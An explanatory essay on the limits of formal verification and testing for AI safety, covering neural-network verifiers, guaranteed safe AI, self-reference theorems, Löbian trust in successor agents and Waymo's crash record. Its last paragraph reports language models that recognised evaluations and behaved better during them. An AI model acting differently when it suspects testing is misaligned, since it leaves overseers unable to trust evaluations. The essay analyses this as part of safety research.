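At the speeds in the head-on property, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second. Even the strong turn, about 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Proving the property therefore shows that the network doesn't give one absurd answer, but not that the drone would survive.

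In the 2022 paper *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran looked at the more important question of whether the networks prevent collisions. They followed the aircraft through a whole encounter, with the network giving new advice as the positions changed. Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly, and another aircraft that only flies straight, they found situations that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs were still correct, but they covered only one piece of advice at a time. Somebody who had heard only that the networks were "verified" would probably have assumed that they prevented collisions.

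Rounding is another gap. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round every result. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker could exploit this to find images that fooled a network even though a verifier had declared it safe for those images. As with trusting the compiler, the proof is about something slightly different from what runs.

### From 300 units to a frontier model

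Newer verifiers do better by keeping track of where each quantity came from. In the small example, each unit's output stays on or below a straight line over the whole range, with a at most (x + 1)/2 and b at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x, so y is at most 1, and no splitting is needed. α,β-CROWN computes such bounds on graphics chips and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. It won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems.

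Some of the competition's image networks have many millions of weights, so size alone doesn't prevent a proof. But the properties being checked are narrow. A typical one is that the network gives a particular photograph the same label even if you make each pixel very slightly lighter or darker. A thousand such proofs cover a thousand photographs and slightly altered versions of them, but not new photographs.

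Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are even harder to prove things about. Their units multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so splitting into on and off is no longer enough. The vision transformers in the competition have had fewer than 100,000 weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. (Gross and Agrawal later worked on the proofs about the 123 libraries.) There are only about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can try them all. The researchers wanted proofs that took less work, and got them by first understanding how the network did the task. But parts of the network's arithmetic had no pattern they could describe, and the errors from ignoring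 these parts added up.

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but some open models have about a trillion weights, roughly 75 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Nobody has proved a useful property of how a model that size behaves. Verifiers may well improve quickly now that AI can help write them, but even an unlimited verifier would need somebody to specify which property to prove.

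### Why nobody can write "does no harm"

For ACAS Xu, the specification could use the network's own inputs, such as "distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet". An AI system that answers emergency calls and dispatches ambulances would take the sound of people's voices as input, and there is no formula for which sounds mean that a caller has chest pain. We could train another network to recognise those sounds, but then the specification would contain a network that nobody has verified.

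"Harm" is even harder to define. Suppose two people call when only one ambulance is free. The system sends it to a man with chest pain, and a woman with a broken hip waits an hour. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than another choice would have, the system harmed her, and it would have harmed the man if it had chosen her. If it means leaving them worse off than they would have been without the system, the answer depends on what a human dispatcher would have done. If only actions can cause harm, the system could avoid it by leaving both of them to wait. People use judgement in such cases and often disagree, but a proof needs one definition that gives the right answer in every case it covers.

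Narrower specifications can go wrong too, because a system can easily satisfy them in ways nobody wanted. A network that always told the drone to turn hard left would meet the head-on property. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, note that safety engineers already treat gaps in the specification as a source of danger, alongside parts that break. Keles thinks the problem grows as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there is no formula.

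It is often more practical to prove something about the ordinary software around a model. A proof could show that the dispatch program never assigns one ambulance to two places, or that an invoice agent's payments never exceed a spending limit, whatever the model outputs. seL4 can also keep a program that contains a model from accessing memory it has no permission to use. These proofs don't require anyone to understand the model. They do depend on the assumptions in the table above, and a very capable model might be good at finding cases where those assumptions fail. They also can't control what the model writes to people, which for a chatbot is nearly everything it does.

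### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go further and prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which says which effects are acceptable;
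- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam 100 metres high. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by at most 3 metres a day, and fully open gates lower it by 4. The specification is that the water must never go over the top. A simple program forces the gates fully open on any day that starts with the water above 95 metres, and otherwise leaves them to the AI system. If a day starts with the water at 95 metres or below, it ends with the water no higher than 98. If a day starts with the water between 95 and 98 metres, the open gates bring it down by at least a metre by the end of the day. So if the water starts at or below 98 metres, it stays there, no matter what the AI system does.

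But a storm could raise the water by 6 metres in a day, or a gate could jam, and the town below would flood even though the proof was valid. Andrew Dickson made the general case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, so they can give certainty about a mathematical model but only an estimate about the physical world. Showing that the model matches the world would take measurements, which are never complete.

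Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can't be perfect, but argue that it only has to be cautious and include its own uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure about the rain can put 5 metres a day into the model instead of 3. The proof then fails, because even fully open gates can't release water fast enough, and the engineer learns that the dam needs bigger gates. Instruments can also check the model against the world while the system runs. If the water rises faster than the model allows, operators know that the guarantee no longer applies and can switch to a backup plan.

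This is a good reply for dams. Hydrologists have long records of rainfall, the physics is simple, and there are usually hours to react. It also makes the assumptions explicit so that other people can criticise them, as a safety case does. But "guaranteed" overstates the result, which is only as strong as the evidence for the world model. The reply is much weaker for a system that advises patients or writes to voters. The world model would then have to predict what people will believe and do, and a cautious version would allow for nearly any reaction, so the verifier could prove almost nothing. Monitoring also helps less, because the harm is done before anyone notices that a million people have believed something false.

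The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the proposal in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The plan was to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, and to try them on practical problems such as running an electricity grid. Progress since then has been uneven. AI systems can now write proofs at a scale that looked unrealistic in 2024, as the work on the 123 libraries and Signal shows, but both projects only had to model a processor and some software. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks in July 2026, and still listed limited use of formal verification and live monitoring as a gap in all four fields.

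## A theorem on AI systems that are both accurate and trusted

The proofs about seL4, Signal and the 123 libraries each concerned particular programs. It would be more convenient to have one AI system that could correctly tell people whether any given program was safe to run. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no system can answer every question of this kind, but a system could still answer the ones it is sure of and abstain on the rest. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that if such a system never makes a mistake, and people assume that it never does, then those people can solve some problems that the system can't.

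### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The theorem depends on how Panigrahy and Sharan define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know", so a system that always does so is perfectly accurate.
- A group of people **trust** a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. One exception is enough to disqualify it.

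This is a thin notion of trust, with no mention of goodwill or of accepting a risk. It also covers any assumption of accuracy, whether based on a proof, a test record or a hunch. But the definitions do separate people's assumption that a system is accurate from its actual accuracy.

The theorem is that a system can have at most two of the three properties.

### A program that does the opposite

Call the system A. Its task is to judge whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they eventually stop on every input instead of running for ever. In the simple version of the proof, A itself always finishes, and it always gives the same answer to the same question. Now somebody writes a program called G:

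> Ask A whether G is well-behaved. If A answers "well-behaved", run for ever. If A answers anything else, stop.

(Programmers have standard ways to make a program refer to its own text, so this is allowed.)

1. Suppose A answers "well-behaved". Then G runs for ever, and the answer was wrong. An accurate system therefore never gives it.
2. Suppose A answers anything else. Then G stops, so G is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be wrong, which leaves an accurate system with only "don't know".
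3. A user who assumes that A is accurate can work through both steps without running anything. She concludes that A won't answer "well-behaved", and therefore that G stops. Given her assumption, this is a proof that G is well-behaved.
4. A can't give the same answer, because giving it would make it false.

More intelligence wouldn't help A. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?" She is wrong whether she answers yes or no. If she says nothing, Bob can correctly say that the answer is no without being cleverer than Alice.

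In the simple version, the user doesn't strictly need to trust A. Since A always finishes, she could run G and watch it stop. Trust only saves her from having to run G, which might take a lot of computation if A is a large model.

Trust matters more in the general version, which also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. In this version, G takes a program P and a step-by-step record T of A examining P. G checks whether T is genuine and ends with A classifying P as well-behaved. If so, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise, G stops. Nobody could test G on all of the infinitely many possible pairs, but if A is accurate, G runs only programs that stop, so G always stops too.

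Suppose A called G well-behaved. Someone could then give G its own text and the record of that verdict. If G finished, its output would have to be the same as that output with "Not" in front, which is impossible for any finite text. G would therefore never finish, and A would have been wrong. The argument holds even if A had only a one in a million chance of giving that verdict, because a record of A giving it would still be possible.

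### Planning, graphs and calibrated predictions

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result by translating programs into other kinds of problem. In a planning problem, the task is to get from a starting state to a goal through permitted moves. A running program can be treated as a planning problem in which each step is a move and stopping is the goal. They take a program that stops only if A answers that it *doesn't* stop. If A is accurate, the program never stops, so a user who trusts A can prove that no plan reaches the goal, while A has to answer "don't know". Assuming also that A always finishes, they construct a problem that does have a plan, which the user can find but A can't.

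Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following links. A computer can always solve this for a finite network by searching, so here the theorem is about how long the system must run. For a suitable network of size T, an accurate and trusted system answers "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. The user can prove in a paragraph that there is no route, however large T is.

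The argument also works for safety. A program could run A to check whether the program itself ever does something harmful, then do something harmful only if A's output is "no". This version assumes that A always finishes and that running A isn't itself harmful.

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibrated systems, a lower standard than never being wrong. If A answers "halts" about a program in a fraction p of its attempts, A is calibrated when the program, which may also use chance, halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. They build a program that runs A on its own code many times to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. The program runs for ever if so and stops if not. It halts at most 1 percent of the time when p is 80 percent, and at least 99 percent of the time when p is 20 percent, so A is badly calibrated in both cases. A is also badly calibrated when p is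 exactly one half, because the program will probably go on sampling for ever. A can stay calibrated only by never answering "halts", although the program then halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing used the same kind of program against a system that must answer yes or no. Because the system can't abstain, it must give a wrong answer about this program. Therefore no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their proof as a restatement of Kurt Gödel's and Turing's arguments. They add the option to abstain and a user who makes an assumption about the system.

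In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Suppose we had a method that could tell whether any program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program X ever stops, we could write a new program that first runs X and then sorts a list. The new program sorts correctly only if X stops, so our method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

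These results rule out a single method that works for *every* program. People sometimes cite them as if they also ruled out proving that an AI system is safe. But a program that only prints "hello" obviously stops, and the proofs about seL4 show that much harder cases are possible. Engineers can also choose which programs they use, and if a verifier can't handle one, they can rewrite it so that the verifier can.

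### Why a reasoner can't prove its own soundness

The user in the proof solved the problem by assuming that A is accurate. If A could prove its own accuracy, it could apparently use the same argument. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem explains why this fails for systems that reason by formal proof. It states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) states that the theorem needs sentences that refer to themselves and three rules about provability. Roughly, the system can prove that each of its theorems is provable, it can prove that this holds in general, and anything that follows from provable statements is also provable. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then S", and suppose the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

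1. Reasoning inside the system, suppose that L is provable. Then "L is provable" is provable as well.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply S, so S is provable.
3. By the starting assumption, S is therefore true.
4. The system has now proved "if L is provable, then S", which is L itself.
5. Since the system has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable, and S follows.

Let S be "0 = 1". A system that could prove all its proofs correct could prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own general soundness, and one that did would be inconsistent, which would be a reason to stop using it. The assumption of soundness has to come from outside the system, which is why con-leche's correctness proof had to assume that set theory is consistent.

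The problem also affects the logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics build in some form of self-trust, which makes them inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

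### Trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Löb's theorem to pose a problem about AI systems that rewrite themselves. For example, an agent that controls a dam might act only when it can prove that the action will keep the water below the top. One possible action is to hand the dam over to a faster successor that follows the same rule.

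The agent can't work out everything the successor will do, because if it could, there would be little point in building the successor. Instead it has to prove in general that whenever the successor proves an action is safe, the action is safe. If both use the same formal system, this amounts to proving that the agent's own reasoning is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They called agents that would approve similar successors "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

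The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker system, and so on. The successor could instead send each proof back for the agent to check, as Lean's kernel checks Claude's proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains that delegation is harder than this because the first agent has to affirm in advance any judgement the second might make, instead of approving one action at a time.

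*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares an agent and its successor to an employer and employee with an unusual balance of power. The original agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent. The successor might fail the original agent without being malicious, for instance because the original didn't fully understand its own goals.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a more basic objection. AI had already moved from logic to statistical learning, and any proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is right about rivers and rainfall, as the dam example in the previous section showed, but less convincing about the successor's code, because whether code follows a rule is a mathematical question. The objection was still a good forecast of how AI would develop,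 since today's models don't choose their actions by proving theorems.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents who reason with probabilities. The derivation above suggests why. Someone who is 99 percent sure of one statement, and 99 percent sure that it implies another, may be only 98 percent sure of the second. Confidence can drop a little at each step, so the argument no longer guarantees its conclusion.

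*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Prices change as the algorithm has more time to compute. The main requirement is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle at around 10 cents. If it stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and make money.

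A reasoner that meets this requirement also learns to trust its future self. In the long run, if it conditions on later giving a statement a probability above 95 percent, it gives that statement a probability of very nearly 95 percent or more.

Paradoxical sentences are an exception. One example is "On day 1,000, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents." If the price that day is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so anyone who knew the price in advance should value it at almost nothing instead of 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust theorem avoids this problem by giving the reasoner access to its future beliefs only with limited precision. The reasoner can take into account that a price will be around 50 cents, but not which side of 50 it will fall on.

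This recovers much of what Löb's theorem seemed to rule out, but nobody could use it to certify a successor. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and the algorithm doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Demski and colleagues try to add the decisions. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. So people trust an AI system if they don't want to change it, and a system trusts people if it is content to let them change it or shut it down.

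They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Their simplest theorem assumes that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Under that assumption, an updateless agent never gains by modifying itself, because it could get the same result by acting as the modified version would. But this agent chooses all its actions in one enormous calculation, so it has no later self to trust.

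Another of their theorems covers an agent that decides one thing at a time, without knowing what it will choose later. Its assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must already know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present the results as mathematical sketches.

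### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita is much more pessimistic, and argues in a June 2026 paper that a fixed AI system can be checked at one moment, but no algorithm can certify that a general system will remain safe as it modifies itself. Only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any important way, could have a lasting certificate.

The claim about fixed systems is true in principle, because a computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states and a checker could go through them all. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such checks can be hopelessly slow, and uses chess as an example of a finite problem too large to search completely.

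The claim about changing systems rests on a theorem that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next change will turn it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a property of what the program does.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that we couldn't predict the next version's safety even if we *knew* that the present version was safe. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0, so the modified program is never safe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can therefore predict with certainty that the next one won't be. In this example, however, no algorithm can determine whether the present version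 is safe.

A different example would support the conclusion. Suppose a system replaces itself with whatever program it outputs on input 0. Even if we know the present system is safe, we can't infer that its replacement is, because the replacement could be any program, and by Rice's theorem no method can correctly judge the safety of every program. But developers could refuse any new version that doesn't come with a proof of safety. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, they would then lose some improvements that are safe but too hard to prove safe.

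The paper also grants that its theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself. This concession is larger than it looks, because a lasting guarantee needs something that stays the same, but that need not be the AI system. In the previous section's dam example, the proof would still hold if the AI system rewrote itself every night, provided it couldn't alter the simple program that forces the gates open.

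Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. That may be a difficulty if the supervisor has to judge the system's behaviour unaided. But if the system has to supply a proof, a small program that never changes can check the proof.

The paper's point about testing is simpler and more convincing. For any fixed, finite list of test inputs, there is a system that behaves well on the list and badly on everything else, so there is good reason not to rely on tests that a developer has seen in advance. Secret, randomly chosen tests would quickly expose a system that failed on almost every input outside the list, but they could easily miss one that failed on only a few.

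### The difference from Lucas and Penrose

Arguments that use Gödel's work to set limits on machines have a poor reputation, largely because of a dispute that the philosopher John Lucas began in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose revived in 1989. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Lucas and Penrose argued that humans can see that these statements are true, and so have mathematical insight that no machine could have. A central objection is that humans, like machines, can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

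Panigrahy and Sharan claim a gap only between human reasoning and an AI system that is accurate and that people trust. The user in their proof needs no special insight, because she gets her conclusion from an assumption about A. If A makes mistakes, her argument fails. They also say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

This seems a fair defence, but the phrase "human-level reasoning" still suggests more than they proved, because the user doesn't have to be human. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also answer correctly about G, though it would have its own blind spot about a program built to contradict that second system. People have the same sort of blind spot, as Alice found, so the paper's definition sets a standard that no individual person could meet either.

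### How far the theorem reaches in practice

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result describes the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that programs which call the AI system judging them may become plausible as systems grow more general. Coding agents can already review software that runs the same agent. But to match the program in the proof, the software would also have to do the opposite of whatever the agent predicted, and few people would write such a program except to cause trouble. If an attacker submitted one, "don't know" would be a good answer.

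Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G. But as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, somebody could then write another program to contradict the new version. They are right that this can be repeated forever, though each new program would be just as contrived.

The theorem does not apply to current chatbots, because they make false claims. If Lean is sound, it does apply to a system that calls a program well-behaved only when Lean's kernel has accepted a proof that it is. The loss is small, however, because users who trust Lean can add its soundness as an assumption and then prove the missing result.

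The theorem also treats trust as all or nothing, but most people who depend on a machine don't assume that it never fails. A user who is 99 percent sure that A is accurate can be at least 99 percent sure that G stops, but she has no proof of it. The result about calibration is closer to how people use imperfect systems, although it too concerns one specially built program. Theorems about self-referring programs can't establish how often a system will be wrong in ordinary use, and a passenger in a driverless car would want to know how often it crashes.

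## Driverless cars: what a safety record can show

Nobody can prove how often a driverless car will crash, because nobody can write a specification of safe driving that covers every street. Passengers who want evidence have to look at how such cars have done so far. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest record. Its robotaxis carry people in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. That record is now long enough to settle some questions about injuries, but not the question of deaths.

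### How far a car has to drive

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a failure in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If a car with failure rate p would manage n clean miles only 5 percent of the time, and our car has managed them, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below p. The distance follows from setting the chance to 0.05:

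> e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p, or about 3/p

The same formula implies that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula to road deaths for RAND, a US research organisation. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, which makes n about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so four million miles without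 one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't show their cars were safe enough by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since collected its miles largely by running a taxi service. Its early passengers therefore had much less evidence that the cars were safe than passengers have now, and their rides helped to supply the evidence available today.

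### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. The page counts every crash in which a Waymo and another road user made contact, whoever was at fault.

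Waymo's own staff did this analysis, though they publish the data and have described their methods in peer-reviewed papers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes one defender of the record who admitted that the analysis would be more credible if someone else did it, but said "no one else has picked up the baton".

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash records of driverless Waymos and human drivers. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They started with the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety agency. Many of these describe bumps that no human driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, so the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that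 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For driverless Waymos, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, which they compared with some 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period and distance | Through June 2026, 271.3 million miles | 2021 to 2024, about 50 million miles |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same without Atlanta |
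| Crashes a person would report to police | Not among its main results | 68% fewer (95% interval: 60 to 75%) |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (79 to 85%) | 81% fewer (68 to 89%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85 to 99%) | No separate rate |

The intervals in Waymo's column reflect chance in its crash counts but not uncertainty in the human rates, so they are probably a little too narrow.

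The IIHS study isn't completely independent of Waymo, which wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. IIHS had no other source for either. An unreported scratch would be easy to miss, but a serious injury is much less likely to go unreported, since it would usually involve police, a hospital and a victim with a lawyer.

### The human baseline

The two injury figures agree closely, even though Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS puts it at 1.49. Waymo's human rate is higher partly because Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. IIHS made neither adjustment, but it excluded minor Waymo crashes, which lowers Waymo's crash rate in its comparison.

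Both approaches are reasonable, but the choice matters a good deal in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. Overall, even if we compare Waymo's higher figure for its own injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) with IIHS's lower human rate, Waymo's rate is about 55 percent lower. This check is rough because the periods differ, but the result clearly doesn't depend on one favourable baseline.

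A more common criticism is that average drivers are a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, often in old cars. The safety engineer Philip Koopman makes this point in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues agree that doing better than the average driver doesn't make a car "safe".

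A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addresses the point about old cars. It compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models, and found 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. But even if such drivers had only half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs.

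Waymo's numbers also look better because many of its cars are empty. About half of the Waymos in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82 percent too. That seems a good answer, at least for crashes hard enough to set off an airbag.

The record therefore supports the fairly strong claim that, on ordinary streets in these cities, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

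### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo has nearly reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record without a death. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. IIHS found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles it studied. At the human rate in the same study, average drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with roughly a one in three chance of being in none. The clean record up to 2024 is therefore encouraging, but only weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

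Cars that have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers are unlikely to kill more people, but they could, because a rare fault at high speed could kill someone without first causing a string of lesser injuries. People who say that Waymo's cars save lives are making a plausible inference from injury data, and should say that it is an inference.

In a new city, it takes many miles to gather enough evidence about serious crashes. Waymo's table lists 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but that result is not conclusive. The cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none. Crashes causing any injury are more common, so they provide evidence much sooner. Waymo had about 7 of them in Atlanta, against an expected 56. A city with heavy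 snow would be a bigger step, because none of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

The safety record shows even less about other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because it didn't know how far the cars had driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files reports, but without their mileage it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen.

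New software is the hardest case because, in principle, every update restarts the count. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet now drives roughly 4 million miles a week. If every car switched to a new version on the same day, the fleet would have to drive for nearly four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that the version beat average human drivers on that measure. For deaths, it would have to drive for about sixteen months without one, and Waymo would surely have updated the software again by then.

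Waymo deals with this by pooling all its versions in the published record and writing a safety case before it releases a new one. The pooled record is then better evidence of how the company approves releases than of how safe the current version is. Pooling is sensible as long as the company stays equally careful. Koopman's estimates assume that updates never introduce new defects, though he says software doesn't work that way. He also worries that pressure from investors could make Waymo expand too fast. If the company became less careful, crash figures would show it only after people had been hurt.

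### Public trust

Americans trust these cars much less than the safety record would suggest. In a survey that the American Automobile Association published in February 2025, 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year earlier. About six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one.

Part of this gap comes from the survey question, which was about self-driving cars in general. A person who trusts Waymo in Phoenix might reasonably distrust a company that won't publish its mileage. The survey also came out well before the IIHS study, when most of the favourable evidence came from Waymo itself.

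But the distrust probably owes little to crash rates of any kind. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that damaged public confidence and ended the programmes responsible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both were good reasons to examine those companies closely. But they are very weak evidence of how often a Waymo crashes, so distrust of Waymo based on them isn't warranted, in the sense that it would be the same whether Waymo's cars were good or bad.

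### The same arithmetic for language models

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use, that failures are independent of one another, and that the system stays the same. Waymo meets the first condition unusually well because its record comes from real trips on the same streets where it will keep driving. It meets the second less well. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but thousands of Waymos run the same software, so a single fault could affect many of them at once.

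Language models do worse on all of these, and people use them far more often. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests it is given. The rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day. The real number may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the model would have to pass three million tests with no failures.

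Those tests also have to differ enough from one another. If a developer writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, a model that can answer a question in one wording can probably answer it in the others. The 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 would, in which case the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 3 percent. Real users are harder to imitate than traffic, because some deliberately look for requests that make the model fail. Failures are also harder to count than crashes, because a wrong sentence in a summary may go unnoticed for years.

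A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software with a similar effect, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, repeatedly described models recognising tests in 2025 and 2026. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial or that someone was probably evaluating them, and in some tests they behaved better when they wrote this.

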